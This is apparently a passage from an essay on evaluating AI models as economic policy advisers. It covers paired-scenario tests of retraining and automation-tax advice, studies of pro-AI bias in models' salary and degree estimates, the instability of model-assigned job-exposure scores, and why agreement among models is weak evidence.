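There may be early signs of trouble from AI as well. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 16 percent in relative terms in occupations exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. When telephone switchboards were automated, by contrast, older operators suffered most. A relative fall doesn't show that the total number of jobs shrank, since some of these young people may have found other work. But an adviser that cites the telephone operators as proof that school leavers will be fine is relying on a pattern that may already have changed.

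The third claim, that retraining solves displacement, has the broadest support. Both economists and the public backed retraining more than any other policy in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that workers who lose their jobs have typically suffered large and lasting drops in earnings. Retraining can reduce those losses if employers have vacancies, if the workers can learn the skills in time, and if those skills aren't automated first.

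The number of vacancies also limits what retraining can do. If 100,000 people lose their jobs and 30,000 vacancies need new skills, at least 70,000 of those people won't get one of the vacancies, however good the courses are. The cynical reply that retraining never works is just as careless, since employers in some places are short of skilled people.

### Reversing one assumption

All three claims are true only under some conditions, so a tester can write pairs of scenarios that differ only in the condition that determines whether the claim is true. In one version, new jobs appear that people can do after a year's training. In the other, machines also do the new jobs. The data, budget, government goals and policy options stay the same.

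Here is an invented result for 100 such pairs. The adviser recommends retraining in 90 of the cases where new jobs appear and in 85 of the cases where they don't. Its response to the reversal is

*R* = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05,

or five percentage points, when the missing jobs should have changed the advice in most cases. With 100 cases of each kind, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the true response could be zero and is unlikely to be above 14 points. Anyone who saw only the first set of cases would think this adviser excellent.

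Looking at the pairs one by one reveals more.

| | No new jobs: retraining | No new jobs: something else |
|---|---|---|
| New jobs: retraining | 80 | 10 |
| New jobs: something else | 5 | 5 |

The adviser changed its recommendation in 15 pairs, ten times in the right direction and five times in the wrong one. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30 percent of the time.

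Before concluding that the adviser is repeating a slogan, the tester should ask it what share of trainees would find work. If it forecasts 70 percent in both versions of the scenario, it has either ignored the missing jobs or rejected the premise that they are missing. If its forecast drops from 70 to 15 percent and it still recommends retraining, it has taken the missing jobs into account but may not have used the forecast in its recommendation. It may also have a good reason to recommend retraining, such as the income that courses pay people while they study. To rule that out, the menu of policies should include the same income without the course.

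Testers can check the effect of familiar wording separately by disguising the scenario. They might keep the same numbers but describe beekeepers who could learn to raise silkworms, with or without buyers for the silk. If the adviser drops the silkworm course when nobody wants silk, but still recommends retraining in the original scenario when there are no jobs, its reasoning is sound and the familiar words probably override it. If it fails in both scenarios, weak reasoning is the more likely cause.

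The set should also include pairs where the pessimistic idea is the tempting one, because otherwise an adviser could score well by being pessimistic about everything. For instance, the scenario could describe dramatic layoffs at famous companies but a severe labour shortage everywhere else.

The published test most similar to this one is a task in *EconCausal*. A model is given the result of one study and has to predict the result of a similar study in a different setting. For example, it is given the effect of a higher subsidy on insurance take-up in a Chinese experiment and has to predict the effect on an American insurance exchange. The two studies had different results in about 30 percent of the 415 pairs.

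On average, 19 models were right 75 percent of the time overall but only 44 percent of the time on pairs with different results. The overall score is only 5 points more than a program would get by always copying the first study's result. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 81 percent of the pairs with different results, while Qwen3-8B was right on 14 percent. The models did about 12 points better on those pairs when they didn't see the first study, so seeing it seems to have misled them.

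Another source of difficulty is that the models rarely recognized cases where a policy had no significant effect, and such cases may be more common among the pairs with different results. The settings also differ in many ways, so evaluators can't tell from a failure which assumption the model missed. A pair built to differ in only one fact avoids that problem, but someone has to work out how the advice should change.

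### Pairs from an economic model of layoffs

An economic model can supply those right answers, at least for an artificial economy. The model in *The AI Layoff Trap* is useful because, in its economy, several popular policies don't have the effects people might expect.

Each firm in a sector can save money by replacing workers with AI. The workers who lose their jobs then spend less, which lowers sales for every firm. A firm keeps all of its own savings but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, so each firm profits from automating more than is good for the firms as a group, even though they can all foresee the result.

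Let *s* be the saving from automating one task, *ℓ* the spending that the sector loses as a result, *N* the number of firms, and *k* a measure of how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. Each firm automates a share of tasks equal to

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*,

while the share that would maximize the firms' combined profit is

(*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*.

The lost spending is *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*, where *w* is the wage, *λ* is the share of income that workers spend in the sector, and *η* is the share of lost pay that they recover through new jobs or benefits.

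The first row uses one of the paper's sets of illustrative numbers, in which AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and *k* equals the wage. The other rows follow from the formulas. The last column is the tax per automated task that would make firms choose the jointly best level of automation.

| | Firms automate (% of tasks) | Best for the firms jointly (%) | Corrective tax (% of wage) |
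|---|---|---|---|
| Seven firms, workers recover 30% of lost pay | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| The same, with a universal basic income | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Wage insurance raises recovery to 60% | 67 | 50 | 17 |
| Better-paid new jobs raise recovery to 120% | 71 | 80 | −9 (a subsidy) |
| One firm, workers recover 30% | 35 | 35 | 0 |

A basic income cushions workers but doesn't change how much firms automate. Everyone receives the same payment whether or not they have lost a job, so it raises sales by the same amount however much a firm automates, and it appears in neither formula. If higher profits attract more firms to the sector, a basic income can even widen the gap, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales.

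The tester can use two cases that differ only in the government's goal. One government wants to protect living standards, and the other wants to slow the layoffs. A basic income is a reasonable answer for the first but not for the second. An adviser that recommends it to both is probably repeating what discussions of AI and jobs often recommend.

The other rows give pairs of cases in which one assumption is reversed. The best policy is a tax on automation if workers recover less than they lost, but a subsidy if they move to better-paid jobs. With one firm instead of seven, there should be no tax. Wage insurance is a subtler test. It narrows the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them, but they automate slightly more because less spending is lost. An adviser that recommends wage insurance to slow automation therefore has the direction of its effect wrong.

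The tax could become a popular idea that advisers repeat too widely. The baseline model has one sector, and each firm's output is fixed. In Fofanah's simulator, where firms could expand, making AI as expensive as human labour more than doubled the rise in unemployment. So the tester can write another pair, one in which lower costs lead firms to expand and one in which they don't. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that their simplifications mostly understate the problem, but this is debatable, since money owners spend in other sectors would create demand there. An adviser writing a real memo should be free to dispute the assumptions, so the test has to state that they hold. The numbers and setting should also differ from the published ones, because newer models may have been trained on the paper.

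### Do models overrate AI?

Enthusiasm for AI is one popular idea that might affect advice on automation in particular. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested for it in 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3.

The researchers first asked for five recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly all the lists on study and start-ups, 61 percent of those on careers and 41 percent of those on investment. The researchers call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI should appear, and because the prompts asked for the best options "right now", wording that other research suggests makes AI a more likely answer.

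The second experiment compared the models' salary estimates with recorded salaries for 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs, matched by occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0 percent and the others by 3.5 percent. In a follow-up, changing only the job title from an ordinary one to an AI one raised the estimate by 10.2 percent, while the recorded difference between such jobs was only 2.7 percent.

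Some of that gap may come from the records used. They are employers' applications to hire foreign workers, and they give the prevailing wage, which is the usual pay for an occupation in an area. Actual pay can be higher. Once jobs are matched by occupation, state and wage level, an AI title can make little difference to the prevailing wage. If employers do pay extra for AI skills, the models are closer to the truth than the comparison implies.

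The third experiment does not have this problem. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials 608 university and college programmes had awarded in a year. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were 28 percent higher for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes, with a margin of error from 13 to 46 percent. All 11 models erred in the same direction in both the salary and degree experiments.

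None of these questions was about a whole economy. The recommendation lists are the least relevant to policy advice, because a list of promising careers involves no claim about employment or growth. The salary results matter more, because the case for a retraining programme depends on what people earn afterwards. For example, a $50,000 course might move someone from a job paying $75,000 to an AI job paying $80,000. Over nine years, the worker would gain $45,000, less than the course costs. An adviser that overestimated each salary by its average in the study would predict a gain of about $101,000 and recommend the course.

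A pro-AI bias could push advice on growth and employment in either direction. An adviser that overrates AI might predict a boom and see no need for support, or it might predict mass layoffs and recommend emergency payments. A tester could find out which by adapting the job-title experiment. In one scenario, an AI system lets insurers handle claims with 30 percent fewer hours of work, and in the other, a new filing method saves the same number of hours. The adviser's forecasts for output, hours and pay should match. The tester must specify that neither the AI system nor the filing method will improve further, because otherwise an adviser could reasonably expect more from the AI.

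### When AI models rate jobs for exposure to AI

Popular ideas about AI can also enter the advice through the data. Many studies of automation start with a score for how exposed each occupation is to AI, and researchers often have a language model assign the scores. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested this practice in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* and described the work in a column, *When the Ruler is Made of the Thing it Measures*.

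Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes a test in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 scored the same task descriptions using the most widely used scoring rules. The average exposure of an occupation ranged from 14 to 51 percent, depending on the model, and two models agreed on as few as 57 percent of the tasks. One model put 3 percent of occupations at high risk, while another put 51 percent in that category. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, but Gemini ranked them much lower.

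These differences affect estimates of what AI does to employment. Suppose employment falls by 2 percent in a county full of accountants and rises by 1 percent in a county full of advertising managers. Exposure seems to reduce employment if a model rates the accountants as more exposed, but seems to increase it if another model rates the advertising managers as more exposed.

Something like this happened with real county data, where the estimated effect went from negative and statistically significant with one model's scores to positive and insignificant with another's. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes this as a reversal, with one model predicting job losses and another job gains. That slightly overstates the result, because the insignificant estimate is compatible with no effect or a small loss. But a government that had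 seen only the first estimate would have been much too sure of it.

Better scoring rules may help. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had models rate 17,951 tasks on eight detailed criteria for how easily AI could learn them by trial and reward. Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores for occupations had a correlation of about 0.97 with those of both GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Part of this agreement arose because tasks that need a human body automatically scored zero, and by Gemini's ratings those were 44 percent of tasks. The new scores also measure something different from the usual ones, and they rank power plant operators much higher and chief executives much lower.

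High agreement shows that a measurement is repeatable, but it can still be wrong. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that exposure scores should rest on outside evidence that others can inspect. One such check is whether people in exposed jobs use AI. Using a national survey, Bick, Blandin and colleagues found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that exposure scores explain some of the differences in use between occupations, but far from all. Low use doesn't prove a score wrong, because workers may not yet use AI where they could. Still, an adviser that plans retraining around exposure scores should say which model produced them and whether another model's scores would change where the money goes.

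### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

A government worried about one model's recurring errors might consult five models. Suppose each is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, a unanimous answer is right almost 99 percent of the time. But if all five repeat the same source, their shared answer is right only 70 percent of the time, no more often than a single model's.

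Even partial copying removes most of the benefit. If the models repeat a shared source on half of the questions and judge independently on the rest, the chance that all five are right is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.434,

and the chance that all five are wrong is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.151.

A unanimous answer is then right 0.434 / (0.434 + 0.151) ≈ 74 percent of the time, so agreement from four extra models raises the chance that the answer is right by four percentage points.

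Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and the models' answers seem to reflect this. In *Silicon Experts*, two models gave the same answer far more often than two economists did. GPT-4o's nearly identical forecasts under different personas suggest that asking one model repeatedly helps even less than asking different models. In He's experiment, taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on the surprising findings only from 69 to 72 percent, because the models mostly repeated the same mistakes.

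Agreement among AI models can be most misleading on questions that the evidence leaves open. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared AI graders with three human examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules were clear, the examiners and the models were about equally consistent. On one point that the rules left open, the examiners split, but 22 of 26 models took the same position or one close to it. A reader who saw only the models' marks would not have known that the point was disputed.

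Combining models' answers can also hide disagreement from another source. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) merged exposure scores from four language models with one based on patents. The merged score had a correlation of 0.96 with GPT-4's and ChatGPT-5's scores but only 0.07 with the patent score. The patent score may differ because it measures a different kind of technology. But if the language models share an error, a method that gives more weight to scores that agree will wrongly discount the one that differs.

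Economists share textbooks too, and many of them underestimated the harm from Chinese imports. That is a good reason to discount a consensus among economists, especially about something new, but a consensus among models should probably be discounted more. Economists disagree more often, work with different data, and can build a career on showing that a colleague is wrong. Models were also trained on economists' writing. When they agree with an expert panel, much of that agreement may come from the same textbooks, so a government shouldn't count it as an independent opinion.

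Testers can measure how many mistakes two models share by using questions with known answers. If each model is wrong on 30 questions out of 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about nine. If both are wrong on 24, the second model is right on only six of the 30 questions the first gets wrong, so it rarely catches the first one's errors. Some extra overlap is normal because certain questions are hard for everyone, so it helps to give economists the same questions and measure their overlap too. Where the overlap between models is large, a government deciding whether to fund retraining will learn more from a survey of employers' vacancies than from another model.
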